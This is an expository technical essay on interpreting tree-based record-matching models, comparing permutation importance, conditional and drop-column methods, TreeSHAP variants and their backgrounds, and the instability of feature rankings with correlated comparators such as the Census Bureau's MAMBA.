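*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on the effect. The main simulation has ten features with values between 0 and 1, and an outcome that is a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, and the others have weights from 0 to 1.5. When the first two were strongly correlated, both rose in the forests' importance rankings, although their weights had not changed. A linear model doesn't have this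 problem, because a feature's shuffled score depends only on its coefficient and spread.

In a simpler simulation of theirs, the outcome depends only on one feature, x1, but a second feature, x2, closely follows it. Trees can split on either, since x2 is a good stand-in for x1 in the training data. Shuffling x2 creates points where it no longer matches x1, and the trees that split on x2 predict those points badly. The shuffling test therefore rates x2 as important, even though only x1 affects the outcome.

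In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times with 2,000 data points each time. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for the first two features rose again, while those of a linear model and a neural network stayed close to their values at zero correlation. By the measure that Borgonovo and colleagues treat as correct, the score for each of the two features should have fallen from 0.167 to 0.033.

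The 0.033 measures the value of knowing the first feature when the second is already known, but that isn't the only reasonable measure. Shuffling the first feature in the true formula, which can't make extrapolation errors, raises the prediction error by 0.167 at any correlation. The two numbers differ because they measure different things, and only the forest's further rise above 0.167 is a mistake. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for scores inflated by extrapolation. In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher under ordinary shuffling than under shuffling that respects the correlation. A perfect model would also show a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that extrapolation inflated the scores.

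The effect of extrapolation on real data varies. In hourly bicycle rental data, Hooker and colleagues found that temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but was quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect on a forest that predicts Boston house prices, but a much larger effect on a linear regression with interaction terms. In the regression, the score of one zoning variable fell from about 220 to 0.72 when they kept the shuffled values realistic. A forest's errors are probably milder because it predicts averages of training outcomes, which can't fall outside the range of those outcomes. I have found no comparable experiment on record-matching data.

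### Why a heavily used feature can score zero

Linked features can also score too low. Suppose a forest uses 13 nearly identical name comparators, the same number that the Census Bureau's MAMBA computes for each business name. Each tree has the same leaves as the example tree but uses only one of the 13, and each comparator appears in an equal share of the trees.

Shuffling one comparator changes the output of only one tree in 13, so it moves a pair's score by at most (0.956 − 0.133)/13 = 0.063. A pair with the same date of birth and similar names still scores at least 0.89, and one with dissimilar names still scores at most 0.20. No pair crosses the threshold of 0.5, so each of the 13 comparators has an importance of exactly zero. Yet every tree uses names, and shuffling all 13 columns together lowers F1 by 0.28, as before.

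scikit-learn shows the same pattern in a forest trained on breast cancer data, where a naive reader of the chart would conclude that no feature matters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, give an example with seven measurements of wheat kernels. One of them, compactness, is a function of area and perimeter. Its importance is nearly zero when the other two are present, although it does help to distinguish types of wheat.

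Shuffling a feature can lower a model's performance even when the model also has a near-duplicate of that feature. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that if a model uses both of two correlated features, the loss from shuffling one need not vanish even as the correlation approaches 1. With two name comparators instead of 13, one wrong value moves a pair's score to 0.544. Before any shuffling, the forest makes the same 90 links at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. However, each comparator's importance rises from 0.05 at the lower threshold to 0.24 at the higher one, where a single wrong value is enough to break a link.

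Some researchers warn that shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated features, and others warn that it hides it. Differences in the error measure and in the features themselves help to explain the disagreement. Hooker and colleagues' simulation used an error measure that responds to every change in the output, and both correlated features had effects of their own. F1 changes only when pairs cross the match threshold, and near-duplicate features can keep them from crossing when one feature is shuffled. A short bar for one of many name comparators is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores names.

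### What the alternatives answer

Several variants avoid impossible pairs or deal with duplicates, but they also change the question. Three methods give these losses of F1 for the example tree at a threshold of 0.5:

| Method | D | N | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | 0.77 | 0.28 | How much do this model's links depend on the feature? |
| Shuffle only among pairs with the same value of the other feature | 0.75 | 0.19 | How much does this model use what the feature adds to the other one? |
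| Drop the column and retrain | 0.91 | 0.09 | How much worse would a new model be without the feature? |

The second method is conditional permutation. Among the 120 pairs with the same date of birth, 75 percent have similar names, compared with 59 percent of all pairs. Swapping name similarities within that group therefore breaks fewer links than swapping them across the whole file.

Grouping pairs like this works for a feature with two values. For continuous similarities, the developer must estimate which values are plausible given the other features. A common shortcut, described in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), is to predict the feature from the others and add a randomly chosen prediction error. This can produce impossible values, such as a similarity of 1.03 when the prediction is 0.98 and the error is 0.05. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by mapping each feature's ranks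 onto a bell curve, generating new values there, and converting them back to the original scale. They prove that the new data have the right distribution if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of correlation, describes the features. Agreement flags and similarities with many exact 1s may fit that model badly.

Dropping a column and retraining creates no artificial pairs. Without N, the new tree links all 120 pairs with the same date of birth and its F1 is 0.82, so N is nearly dispensable. Without D, no pair scores above 0.16, so the new tree makes no links and its F1 is zero. This somewhat overstates the loss, because a developer would lower the threshold, and a threshold of 0.1 would give an F1 of 0.27. The method is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting a field, but it describes a replacement model, not the one in use.

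Conditional permutation and retraining both give near-duplicate features low scores by design, since each adds little to the other. Hooker and colleagues accept this and recommend such methods over ordinary shuffling. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that understating a feature's importance is as serious as extrapolating. Their method changes each feature in small steps near real data points and adds up the resulting changes in the output. In a purely additive model, a feature's score then depends only on its own effect, however strongly it correlates with others. That seems the better goal for someone who wants to know what the existing model computes. But the method relies on small steps, which a yes-or-no flag doesn't allow.

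Zhou and colleagues instead remove a feature and all those that correlate with it, then measure how much accuracy improves when they add only that feature back. This shows how useful the feature would be if its near-duplicates did not exist. On the wheat data, the scores for area, perimeter and groove length rose substantially, and compactness got a small positive score. Their main evidence that these scores are better is that the scores fit what is known about wheat, which is a fairly weak test. With 13 interchangeable name comparators, each would get credit for nearly everything that names contribute, so adding their scores would make no sense.

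For record matching, the simplest remedy is often to shuffle all the comparators of one field together, in the same order. If the field is the name, each pair receives a complete set of name comparisons from another pair, so its Jaro-Winkler similarity and edit distance still agree. The result shows how much the model depends on names as a whole, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than the importance of one comparator among 13. This method also requires no second model. Hooker and colleagues likewise recommend testing correlated features jointly, but they would retrain the model afterwards. If the model is retrained, removing the columns is better than shuffling them. Zhou and colleagues found that shuffling three or more columns lowered a retrained forest's accuracy more than removing them did, because only noise features were available at some splits.

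Shuffling by field can still create impossible pairs when a feature combines several fields, or when blocking links them. If every candidate pair must share a date of birth or a postcode, shuffling the date comparisons will produce some pairs that share neither, which the model would never have scored.

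## How does TreeSHAP divide one match score among the features?

The importance charts described so far cover many pairs at once, but an operator deciding whether to accept the link between the two Anas needs an explanation of a single score. SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divide the gap between one score and the average score among the features. The Anas score 0.956 and the average over the 1,000 pairs is 0.100, so the gap to divide between date of birth (D) and name similarity (N) is 0.856. TreeSHAP is the usual algorithm for computing SHAP values in tree ensembles.

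### Averaging over every order

TreeSHAP is based on a formula from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among members who contribute unequally. In a matching model, the features replace the members and the score replaces the winnings.

Suppose a program knows nothing about a pair and predicts the average score. It then learns the features one at a time, and its prediction moves after each. How far a feature moves the prediction depends on what the program already knows, so the Shapley value averages the movement over every order in which the features could arrive. For feature i out of M features, that is

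φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S, which is any set of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the predicted score given only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

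The values add up to the difference between the score and the average score. A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero, two features with identical effects get equal values, and a feature's value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for each tree. Shapley proved that no other formula has all these properties.

Lundberg and colleagues recommend the formula for trees because it is also consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the value the formula assigns to that feature can't fall. Gain was not consistent on their two trees for fever and cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the SHAP values in the first tree are 30 for fever and 30 for cough. In the second tree, where cough adds 10 points, they are 30 for fever and 35 for cough.

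### What to predict when a feature is unknown

Shapley's proof applies once v is fixed, but it doesn't determine what a model should predict without one of its inputs. The example tree can't get past its first split without a date comparison. The two versions of TreeSHAP handle this differently.

The path-dependent version follows both branches when it reaches a split on an unknown feature, and weights them by the share of training pairs that took each branch. The interventional version fills in the unknown feature with values from a background dataset, scores every filled-in pair, and averages the scores. With all 1,000 pairs as the background, the two versions give these predictions for the Anas:

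| Known features | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| D only | 0.750 | 0.618 |
| N only | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| D and N | 0.956 | 0.956 |

In the path-dependent version, learning D first moves the prediction by 0.750 − 0.100 = 0.650, and learning it second moves it by 0.956 − 0.125 = 0.831. D gets the average, 0.740. For N, the two changes are 0.025 and 0.206, which average 0.115. In the interventional version, D gets 0.675 and N gets 0.181. Both pairs of values add up to 0.856.

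Only one row of the table differs between the two versions, the one where the dates are known to match but the names are unknown. The path-dependent version uses the node those pairs reach, where 75 percent of the 120 pairs have similar names, and predicts 0.75 × 0.956 + 0.25 × 0.133 = 0.750. The interventional version draws the names from all 1,000 pairs, of which 59 percent have similar names, and gets 0.618. High name similarity is more common among pairs with the same date of birth, so the path-dependent version gives it less credit.

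Neither calculation contains an error. They would agree if name similarity were independent of date of birth. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) notes that this holds for independent features in general. Comparison features are rarely independent, because true matches tend to agree on several fields at once.

A third definition, the conditional value, averages the model's scores over real pairs that share the known values. Lundberg and colleagues designed the path-dependent version to estimate it. In the example, the estimate is correct for D, since 0.750 is the average score of pairs with the same date of birth, but too low for N. Pairs with similar names have an average score of 0.155, because 15 percent of them share a date of birth, but the algorithm reports 0.125. It reaches the date split before it has used the name,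 so it applies the rate of shared dates of birth among all pairs, which is 12 percent. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the error to a hidden assumption that the splitting features are independent of the others. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that even for very large datasets, the path-dependent version estimates neither the conditional value nor the interventional one.

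### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the coalitions

Applying the formula directly requires computing v for every coalition. MAMBA, the Census Bureau's business matcher, has 26 features, so there are about 67 million coalitions for each pair.

TreeSHAP works leaf by leaf instead. In the path-dependent version, each leaf contributes its score multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the pair's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. For an unknown feature, it is the share of training pairs that took that branch. The leaf for same dates and similar names contributes 0.956 × 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.086 when both features are unknown, 0.717 when only D is known, 0.115 when only N is known, and 0.956 when both are. Applying the Shapley formula to each leaf separately and adding the results gives the values for the tree:

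| Leaf | Credit to D | Credit to N |
|---|---|---|
| Same date, similar names | 0.7358 | 0.1338 |
| Same date, dissimilar names | 0.0147 | −0.0187 |
| Different dates | −0.0100 | 0 |
| Total | 0.7404 | 0.1151 |

Only features on the path to a leaf can affect that leaf's contribution, so the number of relevant features is at most the depth of the tree. The weights in the formula depend only on the size of a coalition, so TreeSHAP doesn't need to list the coalitions of those features. Instead, it keeps a running total for each size as it moves down the tree and updates the totals at every split. If a path splits on the same feature twice, TreeSHAP undoes the earlier update before making the new one. At the leaf, it removes each feature from the totals in turn to find that feature's share.

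TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. MAMBA has 32 trees, each with a depth of at most 10 and up to 1,024 leaves, so explaining one pair takes about 3 million basic steps, compared with about 2 trillion for the direct method. Lundberg and colleagues report taking 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

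The running time of the interventional version doesn't grow with the square of the tree depth, but it is proportional to the number of background rows. Developers have therefore tended to use small backgrounds. The documentation for SHAP, the Python library most people use to compute these values, recommends 100 to 1,000 rows.

### Faster algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Newer algorithms have largely removed the need for small backgrounds. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, turn each leaf into a short logical condition on which features are known, and group pairs that follow the same pattern of branches. Their program, Woodelf, explained 3 million rows against a background of 5 million in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest earlier method, on any hardware, took 44 minutes. At that speed, a linkage team could use all of its candidate pairs as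 the background.

The path-dependent version has become faster too. In 2021, Karczmarz and colleagues reduced the depth factor in its running time from squared to linear. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) removes most of the remaining factor by rewriting the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p. In the example tree, the expected effect of learning D is then (1 − p) × 0.650 + p × 0.831, and averaging this over all p from 0 to 1 gives 0.740 again. In a deeper tree, the expected effect is a polynomial in p. Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating it at eight fixed points was accurate to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, even in very deep trees.

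On 12 XGBoost models, their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a processor, with a median of 3.84. For 1,000 rows and a model of 1,000 trees trained on census incomes, it cut the time from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. XGBoost adopted the method in June 2026, according to the release notes for version 3.3.0 (2026). The SHAP library calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent values, so its users get the faster method too. For single features, the calculation is algebraically the same as one that Li, Yu and Low published a few months earlier in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026).

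Accuracy was the other reason to replace the old code. TreeSHAP adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding errors grow with depth, and Wettenstein and colleagues saw it become unstable beyond a depth of 32. Linear TreeSHAP also has stability problems, although it ran 4 to 20 times as fast as TreeSHAP in the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmarks on text-classification models with trees up to 100 levels deep. Most matching models use much shallower trees, but Karczmarz and colleagues found that rounding changed the order of the top ten features in a boosted model with trees only four levels deep. The order of two nearly equal bars may therefore not be meaningful.

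Karczmarz and colleagues prefer Banzhaf values, which give every coalition the same weight and are far less affected by rounding errors. Banzhaf values equal Shapley values when there are only two features, but with more they may not add up to the gap, so a chart built from them may not end at the match score.

### From values to charts

A waterfall chart shows the values for one pair. For the Anas, the path-dependent chart starts at the average of 0.100, adds a bar of 0.740 for date of birth to reach 0.840, and adds 0.115 for name similarity to reach 0.956. Bars that lower the score point the other way. Charts normally sort the bars by size, not by the order of the tree's splits.

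The global version takes the absolute value of each feature's SHAP value and averages it over many pairs. The path-dependent values for all four kinds of pair in the example are:

| Dates | Names | Pairs | Score | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | 90 | 0.956 | +0.740 | +0.115 |
| Same | Dissimilar | 30 | 0.133 | +0.379 | −0.345 |
| Different | Similar | 500 | 0.011 | −0.101 | +0.012 |
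| Different | Dissimilar | 380 | 0.011 | −0.052 | −0.037 |

The averages are 0.148 for D and 0.041 for N, and an operator would see them as two bars. The bars don't show the signs, or that names matter a great deal for the 30 pairs in the second row and very little for most others.

About half of N's global bar comes from the 880 pairs with different dates of birth, although the tree doesn't use their names. TreeSHAP credits N for these pairs because it also calculates what the tree would predict if the date were unknown, and the name would affect that prediction. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) object in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* that a feature the model did not use for a given case should get no credit for it. Their alternative, Eject, stops at the first split on an unknown feature and returns the value of that node. Eject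 gives N zero for pairs with different dates. For the Anas, it gives D 0.753 and N 0.103.

The choice between TreeSHAP and Eject can change what a reader concludes about an individual. For one breast cancer patient, Campbell and colleagues found that the feature with the largest TreeSHAP value had an Eject value near zero, while two features with large Eject values had moderate TreeSHAP values of the opposite sign. When operators ask what the model used, they probably mean something closer to what Eject measures. TreeSHAP explains why the score differs from the average, so it can reasonably consider branches the pair did not take.

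Lundberg and colleagues also offer SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from its effect in combination with others. In the path-dependent version, 0.650 of the Anas' gap comes from D alone, 0.025 from N alone, and 0.181 from their combination. The ordinary chart gives each feature half of the 0.181, so most of N's 0.115 bar is its share of the joint effect.

A mean-absolute SHAP chart measures how much a feature moves the score, not whether the movement helps, so unlike permutation importance it needs no labels. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted whether students would answer questions correctly. An early version of one feature leaked the answers in the training data. The feature's share of total SHAP importance grew to 36 percent, while the model's accuracy measure on test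 data fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The SHAP values were faithful, because the model did rely on the feature. Padi and colleagues found the mistake by removing features and retraining.

After the repair, removing the features that TreeSHAP ranked highest reduced the model's performance more than removing random ones. Rankings from gain and permutation importance did about as well. If a developer only wants a list of important features, TreeSHAP may have little advantage over the simpler methods.

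### Choices that the chart seldom states

A waterfall chart compares one pair with a background, and changing the background can change the chart completely. These are the interventional values for the Anas with three different backgrounds:

| Background | Average score | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidate pairs | 0.100 | 0.675 | 0.181 |
| Only the 120 pairs with the same date of birth | 0.750 | 0 | 0.206 |
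| The 1,000 pairs plus 9,000 with different dates and dissimilar names | 0.020 | 0.547 | 0.388 |

The situation in the second row is quite likely to arise by accident. If a developer draws the background from a block that requires the same date of birth, the chart will have no bar for date of birth. The chart correctly shows why the Anas score higher than other pairs in their block, but an operator who thinks it describes the whole model would conclude that date of birth doesn't affect the score.

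Random variation in the background sample matters less. If a developer draws 100 background rows at random from the 1,000 pairs, N's value typically differs from 0.181 by about 0.02. With 1,000 random draws, the typical error is 0.007. Filom and colleagues note that the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the size of the background.

SHAP values also depend on the scale of the score, a choice that is easy to miss. SHAP explains probabilities for scikit-learn's forests, but by default it explains log-odds for XGBoost classifiers. If a boosted model gave every pair the same score as the example tree, its path-dependent values for the Anas would be 6.09 for D and 0.69 for N, starting from an average of −3.71. N's share of the gap is 10 percent on this scale and 13 percent in probabilities. The starting point of −3.71 corresponds to a probability of 0.024, which is lower than the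 average probability of 0.100 because the many pairs with very low scores pull the average down more on the log-odds scale.

A bar of one log-odds unit doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability either. It would raise a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98. Only the library's interventional version can convert the output to probabilities before it computes the values.

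Developers often don't consciously choose the version. Since release 0.47, SHAP has used the interventional version if the developer supplies a background and the path-dependent version otherwise. shapiq, another Python library, defaults to the path-dependent version. The charts look the same with either version.

The choice of version may not matter much for global rankings. The interventional averages in the example are 0.140 for D and 0.045 for N, close to the 0.148 and 0.041 above, even though N's bar for the Anas is more than 50% larger in the interventional version. Padi and colleagues compared rankings of 13 features between the two versions, and across random seeds and data splits. The rank correlations were between 0.989 and 1.000, even though some features were strongly correlated. Their features were distinct measures of student behaviour, so the result may not extend to a model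 with a dozen near-duplicate name comparators.

### One function, two sets of values

Path-dependent values, like gain, depend on the order of the splits, so two trees can give every possible pair the same score and still have different path-dependent values. If the example tree split on names first but gave every pair the same score, its path-dependent values for the Anas would be 0.659 for D and 0.196 for N, instead of 0.740 and 0.115. The interventional values would stay at 0.675 and 0.181, because they depend only on the scores and the background.

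Filom and colleagues constructed a case where the ranking also changes. Their two trees split a square into the same three regions with the same outputs, and score almost equally on the impurity measures used in training, so training could easily produce either one. The two features swap ranks for at least 27 percent of the data. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove the same point with a different pair of trees. Eject has this weakness too.

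This is a stronger objection than the disagreement between versions. Changing the background changes the question, so we should expect a different answer. Here the question and the model's behaviour stay the same, but the answer still depends on how the program happened to store the function. An ensemble averages over many trees with different orders of splits, which probably reduces the effect but isn't guaranteed to remove it. A developer who wants to explain what a model computes therefore has a good reason to use the interventional version, especially now that its computing time is less of an obstacle.

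### Why the bars don't show how close a decision is

Like impurity importance, TreeSHAP doesn't use the match threshold, so its chart is the same whether or not the system links the Anas. Labelling the chart "why these records match" is therefore slightly misleading, because it explains the score rather than the decision to link them.

The bars also don't show what would change the decision. Low name similarity would reduce the score from 0.956 to 0.133 and undo the link at a threshold of 0.5. An operator who subtracted N's bar of 0.115 from the score would get 0.841 and might wrongly conclude that the link would survive a poor name match. The bar is much smaller than the drop of 0.822 because it averages over cases in which the date is unknown, and compares the Anas' name similarity with a mixture of high and low values instead of with a low one.

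They also don't show how far the pair is from a split point. Filom and colleagues prove that, for a tree, both versions are constant within each cell of the grid formed by the tree's split points. The Anas have a name similarity of 0.95. A pair with the same date of birth and a name similarity of 0.851 would get an identical chart, even though one more typing error would probably take it below the split at 0.85. To find out what a change would do, the operator has to score the changed pair.

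### Formal objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve doesn't match the purposes for which people use them. Their critique covers mathematical properties that don't fit what people expect of an explanation, as well as how people use explanations. They advise against the method except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

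One unwelcome property of the conditional definition is that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose the data for the example include a second name comparator that is an exact copy of N, and the tree never uses it. Because knowing either one reveals the other, the conditional method gives each of them 0.053, and the unused copy gets a visible bar.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, provide the argument that SHAP cites for the interventional version. In causal terms, the question is what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a given value, and setting an unused input does nothing. The copy of N therefore gets zero. Researchers often summarise the trade-off by calling interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". (Campbell and colleagues print the labels the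 other way round, but Filom and colleagues use them in this sense.)

The interventional version can create the same impossible pairs as shuffling, because it combines some features of the pair with features from background rows. Janzing and colleagues answer the complaint about unused features, but the calculation still includes the model's scores for impossible pairs.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision. They prove that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they add cases in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero.

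Something similar happens in the example for a pair with the same date of birth and dissimilar names, which scores 0.133. At a threshold of 0.5, dissimilar names guarantee a non-match whatever the dates are, so the date of birth is irrelevant to the decision. Yet its path-dependent value is +0.379, larger in size than the −0.345 for names.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing a decision with a score. The matching date raises this pair's score from 0.011 to 0.133, and SHAP correctly reflects that. If TreeSHAP explains the yes-or-no decision instead, counting a match as 1 and a non-match as 0, the values become +0.33 for D and −0.42 for N. Names now rank first, but the date's value still isn't zero. The proofs of Huang and Marques-Silva concern yes-or-no functions, so they still apply when TreeSHAP explains decisions instead of scores. An operator who wants to know which fields were sufficient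 for a rejection should ask for a minimal set directly. Huang and Marques-Silva also propose an importance measure that respects relevance, and they expect it to be efficient for decision trees.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) contains the result that most directly affects how to read a chart. The result covers every attribution method that, like SHAP, accounts for the whole gap between the score and the baseline and gives a sum of models the sum of their values. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, then for any attribution and any behaviour near a given input, some model in the class has both.

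A model with only one feature shows why, because that feature's SHAP value is just the score minus the average. Two such models might have the same average and both give the Anas a score of 0.956, but one would raise the score if the names were identical and the other would lower it. Name similarity would get the same bar in both, so someone who sees only the bar can do no better than guess at random whether a closer name match would raise the score.

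*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it also proves a positive result for attributions to groups. A developer could treat all the comparators of one field as a single player in the Shapley formula, much as a developer can shuffle them together. This would remove the arbitrary division of credit among 13 name comparators, but it wouldn't restore the information about nearby behaviour that Bilodeau and colleagues show to be missing.

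Another response is to accept these limits and report attributions better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that many apparent contradictions come from different definitions of a missing feature. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. For a TreeSHAP chart, even a one-line caption giving the version, background and scale would let a reader understand why two charts of the same pair differ.

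## Why can the importance ranking change when the model is retrained?

When two features are nearly identical, a tree can make almost the same split with either, and it uses one or the other because of small chance differences in training. Matching models have many such features. MAMBA, the Census Bureau's business matcher, computes 13 similarity measures on each business name, and the average correlation among them is 0.87 in its training data.

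A feature's variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much it duplicates the other features combined. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the others can predict. MAMBA's 26 features have an average VIF of about 72, and for a feature with that VIF, the others can predict 98.6% of its variation. Cuffe and Goldschlag give this as one reason to use a random forest, which they say does not suffer from collinearity (strong correlation among features) the way a regression does. This is true of a forest's predictions but much less true of its importance ranking.

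### Good predictions, arbitrary rankings

A regression can predict well from overlapping features even when the overlap makes its coefficients very hard to interpret. Cuffe and Goldschlag fitted a logistic regression to all 26 features. A VIF of 72 makes a coefficient's standard error roughly 8.5 times as large as it would be without the overlap, and only two of the 26 coefficients were statistically significant. One of those two had an unexpected sign, with higher cosine similarity between addresses counting against a match. Yet the regression had a precision of 0.915 and a recall of 0.926, better than simpler regressions on the average name and address scores. The forest scored about 0.95 on both.

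A forest's importance chart has a similar weakness. Suppose a forest has 32 trees, like MAMBA's, and each tree has the same leaves as the example tree but picks one of two interchangeable name comparators at random. Names as a whole always have an impurity importance of 0.21. Each comparator gets 0.105 on average, but this typically varies by about 0.019 between training runs, and either comparator is equally likely to rank higher. With 13 interchangeable comparators, each appears in about 2.5 trees on average, and typically one appears in none. Retraining could change which comparator leads the chart and which has no bar, without changing any pair's score.

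When two comparators are interchangeable, adding trees makes their importance bars more equal, but which one ranks higher is still random. With 3,200 trees, the typical variation for the two falls to 0.002. Real comparators are not fully interchangeable, and if one is slightly better than another, a larger forest is more likely to rank it higher.

### What MAMBA Lite shows about the dropped features

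MAMBA has a faster option, MAMBA Lite, which trains the full forest, keeps the eight features with the highest impurity importance, and trains a new forest on those. It cuts computing time by two-thirds and lowers precision on the training data by about 0.5 percent.

This shows that a model with these eight features hardly needs the other 18, but not that the 18 are uninformative. When Cuffe and Goldschlag trained separate decision trees on one comparator at a time, none was much better than the rest, and the full forest beat the best of them by only about 3 percent. So many of the dropped features probably predict matches well but duplicate a feature kept in MAMBA Lite. The result also doesn't show that these eight are the best, since another training run might lead to a different eight with just as little loss in performance.

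Selecting features this way has a further risk, because near-duplicate features split importance between them. If 13 interchangeable name comparators evenly split an importance of 0.21, each gets about 0.016. A single feature with an importance of 0.03 would rank above all of them, although the name comparators together are seven times as important. A list shorter than MAMBA Lite's could therefore leave out names entirely.

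### First-mover bias in boosted models

The trees in a random forest are built independently, so their arbitrary choices partly cancel out. In a boosted model, each tree depends on the ones before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the effect of one arbitrary early choice can therefore grow as more trees are added.

Suppose A and B are nearly identical name comparators. The first tree has to split on one of them, and it chooses A because A reduces the error very slightly more. The tree's correction removes some of the error that either comparator could have explained. On this account, A is slightly better at explaining the error that remains, so later trees split on it more often, and over thousands of trees it accumulates most of the importance. With another random seed, B might have come first.

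The claim that the remaining error favours A is the least certain step, and Caraker and colleagues present the growing gap as a hypothesis. A simple calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose boosting fits straight lines instead of trees, the outcome is the average of A and B, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Both start with a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. After one step on A with a learning rate of 0.1, A's covariance with the remaining error is 0.855 and B's is 0.865, so boosting would choose B next. If A does keep its lead, the reason must be how trees split, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

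The most direct experiment used a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As a single boosted model gained more trees, the largest feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily. When Caraker and colleagues spread the same total number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results, that share stayed flat.

Their main simulation had 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten correlated groups of five. They ranked the features by TreeSHAP values and repeated each method 50 times on fresh data. Stability is the average rank correlation between repetitions, so 1 means the order never changes. The table also includes a real breast cancer dataset.

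| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.376 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 | – |
| Average over 30 random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.862 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

The paper's own method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, discards those that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their SHAP values. In the simulation, DASH was no more stable than averaging over seeds, which suggests that the benefit comes from training the models independently rather than from how they are selected.

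The very large model was the least stable at every level of correlation, which fits the hypothesis. But first-mover bias can't be its only problem, because it was the least stable even at zero correlation, where there are no near-duplicate features, and it predicted worse than the other models.

The breast cancer data have 30 features, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9, because radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of a cell nucleus. On these data, averaging over independently trained models raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925. Random seeds only partly explain the low starting score, because the standard workflow picks the best of 30 differently tuned models each time and can therefore select quite different models. Picking from 200 models gave a slightly lower stability of 0.339. Averaging helped less on the superconductor data, where stability rose from 0.840 to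 0.964, and on California house prices, where the rise from 0.969 to 0.978 was not statistically significant.

An ordinary random forest scored 0.922 for the stability of its whole ranking on the breast cancer data without averaging over models, which is encouraging for forests like MAMBA's. But the top features can still change when the overall score is high. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the forest was as stable as DASH overall, but its agreement on the top five features was only 0.375, compared with 0.863 for DASH. An operator who reads only the longest bars might therefore see quite different features in the charts from two such forests.

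### The attribution impossibility theorem

Better training can't fully solve the problem, according to a theorem from the same three researchers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a feature ranking might have:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
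- A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

They prove that no ranking has all three if, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first more importance and another that gives the second more. They call this the Rashomon property.

To prove this, let A and B be two such features. A complete ranking must put one ahead of the other, say A ahead of B. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model. But some model gives B more importance, and a ranking faithful to that model must put B ahead of A, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts B ahead of A.

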